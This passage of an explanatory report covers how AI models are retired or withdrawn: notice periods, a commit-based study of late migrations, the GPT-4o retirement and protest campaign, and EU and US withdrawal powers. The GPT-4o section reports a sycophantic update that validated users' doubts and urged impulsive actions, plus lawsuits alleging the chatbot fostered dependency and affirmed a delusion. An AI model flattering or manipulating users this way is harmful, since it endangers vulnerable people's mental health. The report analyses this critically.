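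No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether any of these steps lowers the use of a withdrawn model. The download count for Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggests that a "deprecated" label doesn't end demand, but it doesn't measure how many people the label put off. A host could measure this quite easily by adding warnings to a random selection of outdated models and comparing their downloads with those of the rest.

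### Permanence as a benefit

Some people regard the difficulty of withdrawing open weights as an advantage. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. A developer could earn the point for one indicator either by disclosing a deprecation policy or by having a model that faced no risk of deprecation, such as one with openly released weights.

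It is reasonable for downloaded copies to stay usable after a routine retirement. A company that has downloaded a model can keep its product running after the developer loses interest, and a scientist can repeat an experiment on the same version years later. Old models and datasets can also be worth studying because of their faults. Peng and colleagues cite the scholars Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who worry that when a dataset disappears, nobody can examine the assumptions built into systems that still use it.

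"No risk" is too strong because users can still lose the official download page, documentation and licence, as they did with MS-Celeb-1M. And the indicator covers only the people who want to keep using a model. If a model turns out to be hazardous, its permanence protects their access but prolongs the risk to everyone it might harm.

Most open models will probably never need an urgent withdrawal, so permanent access to them benefits users and does little harm to anyone else. For the few that do, the harm could be severe, and the developer can't reverse the release. Developers could give researchers part of the same benefit more safely by archiving old weights and giving vetted people access, but they can choose this only before publishing the weights.

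## Retired model APIs: what developers do before and after shutdown

A company that runs its models only on its own servers has no outside copies to track down. But closing an endpoint breaks any software that relies on it, unless someone has already switched the software to another model. In the first large study of such retirements, most developers made the switch after the shutdown.

### From announcement to error message

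After the announcement, a model works as before until its shutdown date. After that, Anthropic's API returns a 404 ("not found") error for any request to it. Google has begun to redirect requests instead. On 8 October 2026, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google deprecated it and started sending its traffic to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's changelog lists no earlier warning.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and image generators, and as little as two weeks for previews. Its recent practice doesn't always seem to match. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API three months later, on 14 January 2027, and its list of shutdowns gives no safety or compliance reason for the shorter notice. OpenAI has also changed the promise. In August 2026 its *Deprecations* page did not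 yet include image generators in the three-month group.

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and every retirement date it has set since December 2025 has come 60 to 62 days after the announcement. It also publishes a "not sooner than" retirement date for each active model, which for Claude Opus 5.5 is 22 September 2027.

As of May 2026, Google Cloud announced a stable model's retirement date once it had released the next stable version, and blocked new access to the old model one month before that date. For some models, it gave only a "not before" date.

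### Four in five changes came after shutdown

To find out when developers switched from retired models, Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-hosting site GitHub for commits (saved changes to a program) whose messages combined the name of a retired model or endpoint with words such as "deprecated" or "migrate". The search found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects from 2024 to September 2026. Of these, 5,139 matched an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and 3,933 of those concerned a model or endpoint that had already been shut down.

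Two people independently read a sample of 300 commits found by keyword matching and agreed that only 62% were genuine moves away from a retired model. Most of the false matches were commits made before shutdown, so correcting for them raised the share of changes made after shutdown from 72% to an estimated 82% (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%). The median change came 39 days after shutdown and 158 days after the announcement.

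A late change doesn't always mean something broke. The two readers classed only 40% of the genuine late changes as repairs to a live product, although Kim's abstract describes the 82% as changes made after the application had started failing. Another 45% looked planned and mentioned no fault, and 14% only tidied lists of models. On those figures, about a third of all the migrations (0.82 × 0.40 ≈ 0.33) clearly repaired something broken. The true share may be higher, since programmers often leave the symptom out of the message.

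Popular projects were no better prepared. After Kim removed projects that mainly catalogue models, the late share was between 80% and 82% at every level of popularity. Of the late changes, only 9% came within a week of shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. Some of these programs probably had no users at the time, since developers would be unlikely to leave a busy product broken for three months.

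### Sixty days against a year

The late share ranged from 79% to 97% for five Claude models retired with 60 to 76 days' notice. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, an endpoint for building chat assistants, on 26 August 2026, and the late share there was 13% or 14%, depending on the calculation. Kim estimates that making the notice period 2.7 times as long cuts the odds of a late change by about three-quarters, and calls notice length the policy most clearly associated with whether applications break.

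Pooling the study's figures for individual retirements, without the correction for false matches, gives a less even pattern:

| Notice | What was retired | Commits | Made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–76 days | five Claude models | 1,703 | 86% |
| 114 days | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 | 98% |
| 179–234 days | five OpenAI models or model families | 369 | 78% |
| 365 days | Assistants API | 217 | 14% |

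Extending the notice from two months to six or seven lowered the late share only from 86% to 78%. If Kim's estimate held across the whole range, the share would have fallen to around 53%. Nearly all the improvement comes from the one retirement with a year's notice, that of the Assistants API, which was unusual because developers had to rewrite part of a program to leave it. Replacing a model often just means changing its name in the code. As Kim acknowledges, a big job may itself encourage people to plan ahead.

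The 14% is also too low, because Kim collected the data about a month after the Assistants API closed, and only 27% of late changes across the whole study came within about a month. If the remaining Assistants users are equally slow, late changes will eventually make up about 38% of the total (0.14 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 0.52 late changes for every 0.86 early ones, and 0.52 ÷ 1.38 ≈ 0.38).

The study's method of counting early changes also exaggerates the effect of notice. It leaves out commits made more than 30 days before the announcement, so a developer who drops a model 100 days before shutdown counts as early if the notice period was a year but isn't counted if it was 60 days. Suppose ten developers leave a model every month, whatever the provider announces, and the study follows them for six months after shutdown. It counts 60 late changes in either case. With 60 days' notice, it counts three months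 of early changes (30), so 67% of the changes are late. With a year's notice, it counts 13 months of early changes (130), so 32% are late, even though the notice didn't affect when anyone left.

The gap between 86% and even 38% is wider than that, so a year's notice probably helps. The study gives much weaker evidence that six months is better than two. It also covers only public code with commit messages that name the retired model. Companies with staff to watch for deprecations may do better, and abandoned projects that never switch aren't included.

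### Dates that move

Google gave developers long notice that it would shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the date was uncertain. It published an "earliest" shutdown date when it released the model, later set a firm date of 31 March 2026, and then postponed it to 1 June. Kim found that developers made a nearly constant 23 to 29 commits a week to move off the model from February to July, with no rush before the deadline and no surge in repairs after it. In the week after three of the Claude shutdowns, by contrast, developers made fixes at 25 times the earlier weekly rate.

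One explanation is that developers don't hurry to meet a deadline that may move. But the line would also be flat if Google shut the model down gradually or if developers depended on it less, and Kim can't tell these explanations apart. The timing of the postponement is also uncertain. Kim places it in early March, but Google's changelog gives the 1 June date in an entry for 18 February, though Google may have edited that entry later.

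Developers have had other reasons to doubt Google's dates. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one customer was preparing for a deadline of 17 June 2026, although the intended replacements were still previews. On 18 September Google wrote that the 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. On 2 November it deprecated both, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, and on 1 December it began redirecting their traffic. In September, 18 days before an image model was due to be retired, Google Cloud also postponed the retirement by more than five months (Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*). Each extension helps customers who aren't ready, but it also gives all customers a reason to delay preparing for later deadlines.

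### Hard-coded names and silent failures

In 94% of the migrations Kim examined, developers had to edit the program's source code, not just a settings file or documentation. Kim concludes that they had hard-coded the model's name, or written it directly into the program. The figure probably overstates how common hard-coding is, because a developer who keeps the name in a setting outside the code can change it without making a commit, and that change would not appear in Kim's data.

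Switching a program to a replacement model usually takes only a small edit. Programs that only send prompts needed a median of six new lines, and agents that use tools needed 63. Programs built on fine-tuned models needed 693, because the old fine-tuning is useless with a new base model. Changing the model name in the code isn't always enough, since some replacement models reject settings that the old one accepted.

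Some programs failed without anyone noticing. In 14 of 180 genuine migrations (8%), the code had caught the error and kept running, for instance by returning an empty result or an apologetic chat message. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. This kind of error handling keeps a program running through a brief fault, but after a model is retired it also hides the error, which is the only notice some developers would have received.

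Few developers changed providers. Of the 2,236 commits that named a destination, 8% moved to another company's model and 16% added a second provider. Developers whose programs had broken were no more likely to leave than other developers. Kim argues from this that a provider would lose few customers by giving longer notice. Longer notice would still cost money, because the provider has to keep hardware running for the old model.

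Projects did not clearly learn from experience. In 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of changes were late both the first time and afterwards. Fixes did come sooner in later retirements, at a median of 22 days after shutdown instead of 45. With so few projects, the true share of late changes could have risen or fallen by as much as 13 percentage points.

### Why long notice is wrong for a hazard

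A rough calculation shows how much extra use of a dangerous model a long notice period allows. Suppose that 1,000 applications use a model and that the number falls in a straight line over a notice period of *T* days, until a share *s* is left at shutdown. Then:

**application-days of use = 1,000 × T × (1 + s) ÷ 2**

If the late shares in the table are a rough guide to *s*, 60 days' notice results in 1,000 × 60 × 0.93 = 55,800 application-days of use, and 860 applications fail. A year's notice results in 1,000 × 365 × 0.57 ≈ 208,000 application-days, and 140 applications fail. The longer period prevents 720 failures, but the model gets almost four times as much use.

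For a model that is merely old, the 720 failures are a good reason to wait. If each day of use could injure someone, the provider should accept more failures to stop sooner. Stopping sooner requires an exception to the usual notice period. Microsoft, for example, reserves the right to shorten notice when a model on its Azure cloud has security or compliance problems.

Even 60 days is a long time to leave a serious hazard in place. Most of the developers in Kim's study didn't use the notice period, so it only delayed the failure for them.

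### Warnings that reach the program

An email about a model's retirement goes to whoever opened the account, and that may be a contractor who left years ago. Kim found several commits by developers who had learned of the retirement from a 404 error, and suggests putting the warning in a header of the API's responses (a line of technical information sent with each answer) and in the logs of the provider's software tools. Such a warning reaches every program that still uses the model, including programs whose owners the provider can't identify.

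OpenAI's API already provides shutdown dates for models due to be retired, and Google added similar information for some Gemini models in January 2026, but a person or program still has to check the dates. Kim proposes an automatic test that compares the model names in a program with the providers' lists and blocks new releases until developers replace any model that is about to be retired. This could catch most hard-coded names, though it wouldn't help a program that nobody updates.

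Studies of older software give little reason to rely on deprecation warnings alone. Kim cites work by Robbes and colleagues, who found that many projects written in the Smalltalk programming language never reacted when a function they used was deprecated. Sawant and colleagues found that Java developers mostly ignored such warnings. In both cases the old function generally kept working, so ignoring the warning had no consequences. A hosted model stops working when it is shut down, which gives developers a stronger reason to act, but only if they believe the provider will keep to the shutdown date.

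Scheduled brief outages, often called brownouts, make the shutdown date harder to ignore. For example, the provider might switch the model off for an hour several weeks before the shutdown, then restore it. Programs that still use the model fail while developers have time to fix them. The provider could start with a few minutes at a quiet time and make each outage longer. A brownout would miss programs that are idle, and programs that hide errors might hide this one too. No study seems to have tested brownouts on AI models, so the case for them rests on how they work.

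Redirecting requests to a successor model avoids the outage. It also ends use of the old version immediately, even by developers who haven't read the shutdown notice, so it is attractive when the old model is hazardous and the successor doesn't share the flaw. But a program may start behaving differently without its owner knowing. When Google redirected Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, it billed customers at the new models' rates. Releasebot lists changes that could break existing software, including some message formats the successors no longer accept.

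The replacement may also reach different conclusions. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) reanalysed tests in which language models had approved or declined 50 cases. It compared Llama 3.3 70B with GPT-OSS 120B, a replacement recommended by Groq, which hosts both. The decision differed in 19 cases (38%), and approvals fell from 23 to 6. The two models ran with different settings, and the researchers chose the comparison after the data existed, so the 38% can't be generalised to other replacements. But a company that uses a model to screen applications would want to know about a difference like this before switching.

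### Other routes to the same model

Cloud companies set their own retirement dates, which can keep a model available for months after its developer retires it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku until 10 September 2026, 143 days after Anthropic retired it on 20 April. Bedrock kept serving a model from the Canadian company Cohere for 338 days after Cohere retired it. Ku and Siddiqui found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 also had later shutdown dates on Google Cloud than at Anthropic.

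Each reseller sets its own timetable. Microsoft closes a generally available model to new customers a year after launch and schedules its retirement for 18 months after launch. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, emails customers 14 days before a retirement and removes the model from its control panel a week later, though existing programs can use it until the retirement date. It may adjust these dates to match those of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Closing a model to new customers first is sensible in any withdrawal because it stops use from growing without breaking anyone's software.

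In a routine retirement, different shutdown dates across services are mostly a convenience, since a customer who misses one deadline can switch to another service. But when a model is retired because it is dangerous, they limit the provider's control, because customers can make the same switch by changing a few lines of code. In July 2026 Google Cloud gave three months' notice that it would close 16 endpoints for open models, including versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, which customers can run on another service.

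A reseller can also redirect requests itself. On the forum of Vercel, a web application host, a customer asked, "does vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?" Staff replied that they had rerouted Gemini 3 Pro requests to version 3.1 because many customers' apps relied on the old model and would otherwise have gone down. The customer, who had noticed the difference in his own tests, objected to paying for one model and getting another.

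### What researchers lose

A scientist who tested a commercial model can't rerun the experiment once the provider shuts the model down. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, measured how often this happens soon after publication. They used a language model to find AI model names in the abstracts of biomedical papers published since 2022, then looked up when providers had retired or planned to retire the 50 most common. The final set had 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers.

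In 3,715 of the mentions (41.6%), the retirement date fell within two years of publication or had already passed. In 256 cases (2.9%), the provider had retired the model before the paper appeared. This was true of a third of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5. Open-weight models, which researchers can archive and run again, made up only 12% of mentions.

The 41.6% figure is already out of date. When the team compiled its list, OpenAI had set no retirement date for GPT-4o, which accounts for 1,318 mentions. OpenAI has since chosen January 2027, so every GPT-4o paper published from mid-January 2025 onwards now falls within two years of the model's retirement. If all 1,318 did, the share would rise to about 56%. The team's own method also relies on a model due for retirement, because it used a version of GPT-4o to read the abstracts. It accessed that version through Azure, though, which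 may keep it longer.

A result can still be correct if no one can rerun the experiment, and readers can still check any saved outputs. Losing access to the model matters most when someone doubts the result or wants to know how the model would have handled a different case. It would also matter after a safety withdrawal, when outside researchers might need the model to find out what went wrong. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its released models, so that work would still be possible, but only with the company's help.

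### Names that outlast the model

A model can also change while its name stays the same. Many providers offer an alias, a short name that points to whichever version they currently recommend. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the alias `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases in 19 months, according to Abraham and Bucknall. Only two of the nine developers they audited in 2026 published a central list showing which version each alias pointed to.

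Two researchers audited nine developers' public documentation and API access, scoring them on 29 questions about versions, changes, retirements and safety tests. The developers averaged 44% of the available points. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one the company had tested. One researcher did the scoring and the other checked the evidence, so individual scores may be debatable. A low score means only that outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had secretly changed its models.

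This makes a withdrawal hard for outsiders to verify. If a developer announces that it has replaced a hazardous version behind an alias, customers and regulators see the same name before and after, and have to trust the company's statement. Six of the nine developers also have terms of use that prohibit or could discourage the independent testing that might reveal a difference.

Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a fingerprint of its contents. A regulator with the fingerprint of a hazardous version could check whether Replicate still offered it.

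## GPT-4o: retiring a model that users wanted to keep

Developers can usually replace a retired model by editing a few lines of code, but when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its ChatGPT app, some people said they had lost a friend. The model had been the app's default for 451 days, and OpenAI needed two attempts to retire it. A few months before the first attempt, the company had withdrawn one faulty version of GPT-4o in about two days.

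### The rollback of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health and make them too emotionally reliant on the model.

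OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal data that something was wrong. That night staff changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company went ahead because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Training also relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A model that flatters people tends to do well on measures of whether people like it, so its popularity is weak evidence that it is safe.

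The rollback removed only the fault that the update had introduced. OpenAI wrote that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The lawsuits that followed covered more than those few days in April.

### Removed, restored and removed again

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o on 7 August 2025. Users protested, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back the same month, but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI later said that some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

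In September OpenAI confirmed that when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, ChatGPT could switch to GPT-5 or a slower reasoning model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). This partly withdrew GPT-4o in another way, by removing it from some of the conversations where it seemed most likely to do harm while leaving it available for the rest.

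On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would finally retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI said it was doing so because newer models now had more personality and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that existing conversations moved to newer models, while business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April.

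The 0.1% figure understates demand. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to court papers published with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), so 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand people. Only subscribers could choose the model, and they had to select it themselves. If one user in 20 subscribed (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

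OpenAI said that the API would not change for the time being, and that it would give advance notice before retiring the model there. But on 17 February it removed `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the API's name for the version used in ChatGPT. Wu reports that the newest remaining version dated from November 2024, so anyone who moved to the API after the removal to keep using GPT-4o would have found an older model than the one they knew.

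| | The April 2025 update | GPT-4o as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use in ChatGPT | about 5 days | 641 days |
| Who raised the alarm | testers, then users | families and other plaintiffs |
| OpenAI's stated reason | sycophancy | low use, better successors |
| Replacement | the previous version | GPT-5 and its successors |
| Time needed to withdraw it | about 2 days | 190 days from first to final removal |

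Familiarity probably explains much of the difference in speed. Users had only a few days to get used to the faulty update before they went back to a model they already knew. By August 2025, many had used GPT-4o for more than a year. OpenAI could also choose its timing in the second case, which it didn't treat as an emergency.

The reversal may have made the second retirement harder by showing users that protest could work. In Wu's data, posts demanding that OpenAI keep the model peaked around the February retirement, at a higher level than in August, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

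### What users said they had lost

In August 2026, Wu published the largest study of Keep4o, the campaign to save GPT-4o. It covers 61,846 original X posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini sorted the 57,419 posts that made sense on their own into categories Wu had defined.

About 40% of those posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship; 31% mentioned the model's style or the quality of its answers; 29% mentioned users' rights; and 28% mentioned the lack of an equal replacement. (A post could count under two reasons.) *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes one Japanese user who wrote of the model's removal, "That bond is gone. I cried all morning."

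These percentages describe a campaign, not GPT-4o's users in general. People who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag, and the average account posted about ten times, so the most active campaigners count for more. Wu has also checked only part of the coding. One person and five AI models recoded the reasons in 200 posts, and the person's agreement with the majority of the models ranged from moderate to good. Nobody has checked the coding of users' demands in the same way.

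An earlier study, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), found a smaller share of posts about attachment. It examined 1,482 posts about the August 2025 removal. About 27% expressed a relationship with the model, and 6% expressed both a relationship and reliance on it for practical tasks.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, suggests interpreting the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgment that the new model was less capable. That may be true of many users, but it is too simple for the movement as a whole. In both sets of posts, most writers gave a reason other than a relationship or no reason at all. Some may have been attached without saying so, but someone who posted about a broken work routine could also have been upset only about the routine.

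### The case for keeping it

Users had built habits around GPT-4o's behaviour, which a newer model with better average scores did not necessarily preserve. A writer may have spent months learning which prompts produced useful drafts. One user in Lai's study called losing GPT-4o without notice "a huge blow to business." Large companies can negotiate contracts or run their own systems, as Wu points out, but individuals have to accept the provider's timetable.

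The accessibility argument is a stronger version of the same one. A person whose disability makes it hard to organise a day or interpret a message may rely on how one model explains things. A replacement that is better for most users doesn't help that person if it loses this way of explaining. Wu's categories combine accessibility with equality and other public concerns, which together appeared in 5,763 posts, so nobody knows how many users made this argument. Even if only a few did, it would deserve an answer, because they may have the fewest alternatives.

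Many users also objected that nobody had asked them. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. They made the same complaint about sensitive conversations, which OpenAI could switch to a model the subscriber hadn't selected. This objection has some merit even if the switch made users safer, because people can't agree to a change they don't know about.

In Wu's study, 27,560 posts contained a specific demand. The most common, found in 46% of them, was for OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility for the effects. Demands for access to GPT-4o appeared in 42%, demands for a fairer transition, such as longer notice, in about 12%, and demands for compensation or a similar remedy in 1%. OpenAI's behaviour had added to the anger. At the GPT-5 launch it had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy, and in November a staff member posted that he hoped the model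 "dies soon".

Wu recommends that providers disclose major changes to a model in service, help people move established uses to another model, and offer some way to preserve or keep using a model after retirement. Wu also recommends that providers consult users before deciding. Most of this is reasonable for a model that is merely old. For a hazardous one, consultation and continued access would prolong the danger, but an explanation would take little effort and might persuade some people to stop using it.

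### The safety case and the lawsuits

OpenAI did not present the retirement as a safety measure, but in August 2025 it had written that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, which it restored that same month.

The most serious allegations against OpenAI come from people who are suing it. On 3 February 2026, ten days before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a judge in San Francisco agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits from across California. In a memorandum supporting the request, plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and had not warned users of the risks. They said ChatGPT fostered psychological dependency by remembering intimate details, imitating human empathy, affirming users' emotions and always being available. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that all the cases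 allege GPT-4o is a defective product.

Another suit concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself. It alleges that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to halt the family's case. Even if an adult can accept a risk to their own mental health, they can't accept it for a relative, and Adams never chose to take it.

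The coordinated proceeding has grown but is still at an early stage. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the proceeding included 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would protect the company from the stricter rules of product liability. No court seems to have decided yet whether GPT-4o caused any of the harm.

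Lawsuits also can't show how often such harm occurs. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would have had a mental-health crisis whichever model they used, and the complaints describe only the worst cases. But OpenAI's account of the April update supports part of the plaintiffs' argument, that a chatbot can reinforce a user's negative emotions and that ordinary testing can miss this.

Retiring GPT-4o may not have removed the hazard. One of the newer lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations and did not intervene when he expressed suicidal thoughts in late March, more than a month after GPT-4o left the app. If the allegations are true, a successor had a similar flaw.

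In October 2026 eight US states brought their own cases against OpenAI, accusing it of making unfounded claims about ChatGPT's safety. The states cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company tried to make users dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and is adding more, though "no system can be perfect" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

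### When the most attached are the most at risk

If the plaintiffs are right, the qualities that made people want to keep GPT-4o also made it dangerous. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night has more to lose when it disappears than someone who uses it to fix spreadsheets, and is at greater risk if it encourages a delusion. No study seems to have tested whether the most attached users were at greater risk, but the possibility is plausible enough that a provider should plan for it.

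An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a model has a million users, 10,000 of whom are strongly attached to it. Each year it seriously harms one in 1,000 of the attached users (10 people) and one in 100,000 of the others (about 10 people). The provider then makes a safer model the default, and all the attached users switch back to the old one, along with 1% of the others. The number of people using the old model falls by 98%, to 19,900, but the number it seriously harms each year falls only by half, from about 20 to about 10.

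When a model becomes optional, the users who stop using it could mainly be those who were never in much danger, so a low share of use, like OpenAI's 0.1%, is weak evidence that little harm remains.

Providers shouldn't treat protest itself as a sign of dependency, though. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. That may well happen, but people whose work has been disrupted will protest too, and a provider that dismisses every objection as dependency can't learn from any of them. In Wu's study, 3,563 posts objected to such stigma, including descriptions of GPT-4o's users as addicted or delusional.

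Attached users also have a reason to look for a substitute, whereas most owners who returned a Galaxy Note 7 could choose another phone. They might use GPT-4o through the API, which presumably lacks ChatGPT's system for switching sensitive conversations to another model. They might also move to another company's chatbot or to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. In Wu's data, 976 posts asked for long-term preservation or independent use, including calls for OpenAI to release the weights. Releasing the weights would have satisfied those users but made any later withdrawal for safety almost impossible.

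A good replacement gives people less reason to leave. OpenAI says it used feedback about GPT-4o to give GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and to let users adjust how warm the models are. But warmth may be part of what makes people dependent on a model, so a successor that satisfies everyone who misses GPT-4o might also bring back the same hazard.

Sudden removal may itself cause harm. Wu cites a 2024 study by Banks in which some users of Soulmate AI, a companion app, described losing it when it shut down as a death. Two weeks' notice gives people time to prepare and find other support, but it also prolongs any dangerous relationship a user has with the model.

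### Where the users went

According to OpenAI, most people had moved to GPT-5.2 before the retirement. Anyone who resumed a GPT-4o conversation afterward continued it with a successor model. No one seems to have published a count of how many of the remaining users accepted the new model, moved to the API or a competitor, or gave up chatbots.

The Keep4o posts are little help in determining whether users switched to alternatives. Only 1,331 of them (2.3%) were mainly about alternatives, such as other services or the API, and people may write about an alternative without using it. The data end on 31 March 2026, less than seven weeks after the retirement. It is also unknown whether the people most attached to GPT-4o became better or worse off without it.

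OpenAI could answer part of the question by checking its own records for how many of the subscribers who chose GPT-4o in January 2026 were still using ChatGPT that summer. Finding out what happened to those who left would require asking them.

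## How a hazardous model can be withdrawn: powers, steps and a worked example

OpenAI itself chose when to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The European Commission could not have demanded it in February 2026, because its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models took effect only that August. By then, the US government had used export-control law to make Anthropic shut down two new models. Such powers determine who can demand a withdrawal, but whether use then ends depends on the provider and on everyone else who serves the model or holds a copy.

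### Recall and withdrawal in EU law

The EU AI Act uses "withdrawal" more narrowly than everyday English does. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawing an AI system as trying to stop its supply to the market, and recalling it as trying to get it back from organisations that already have it or to disable it there. The amendments of July 2026 left both definitions unchanged, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

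Both definitions cover AI *systems*, and a model becomes part of a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface, so they don't strictly cover a model on its own. For a hosted model, the difference between withdrawal and recall hardly matters, because closing the endpoint stops both new supply and existing use. With open weights, deleting the download page would count as a withdrawal, but a recall would have to deal with copies on other people's machines. Recall is defined by a measure's aim, so a developer might satisfy the definition just by asking people to delete their copies. The definition also mentions only "deployers", which excludes people who use AI privately.

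Providers of high-risk systems will have to act without waiting for an order. These systems are used in fields such as hiring, education and law enforcement, or as safety components in regulated products. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and tell the authorities.

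An amending regulation has postponed that duty to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that stand-alone systems already on the market by the 2027 date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards, though those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2030. A hiring tool sold to private firms in 2026 and never substantially modified could therefore stay exempt indefinitely.

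The Commission's power over general-purpose models applies now. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". It may also request milder mitigation, but only after a formal evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The withdrawal clause doesn't repeat that condition, so as worded, the Commission could request a withdrawal without finishing an evaluation. Before making a request, the Commission may hold talks with the provider, and it can make commitments offered in those talks legally binding.

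The power is stronger than the word "request" suggests. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum fine for providers at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph is less confident about the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, because it has few staff and can draw on even fewer independent experts able to evaluate the most advanced models. The rules also leave a gap for older models, since those on the market before 2 August 2025 are covered only from 2 August 2027, according to European Commission guidance. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-4o from its API more than six months before that date.

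So far the Commission has requested information from companies and warned that it could recall models, but it does not appear to have ordered a recall. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), to more than 30 companies (Global Relay, *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*). On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told journalists that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

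### The American order of June 2026

The US government has come closest to ordering a model withdrawn. On 12 June 2026 it directed Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, three days after launching them (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The apparent reason for the order was a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards, that let users search software for security flaws. Anthropic replied that the problem was minor and that competing models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same thing (Siddiqui, 2026, *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*).

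The shutdown took effect quickly. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reports that the programmer Simon Willison logged a last successful request before the API began returning a 404 error. Vercel, a reseller of model access, also suspended Fable 5 for all its users. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a Commerce Department review. Anthropic restored access the next day.

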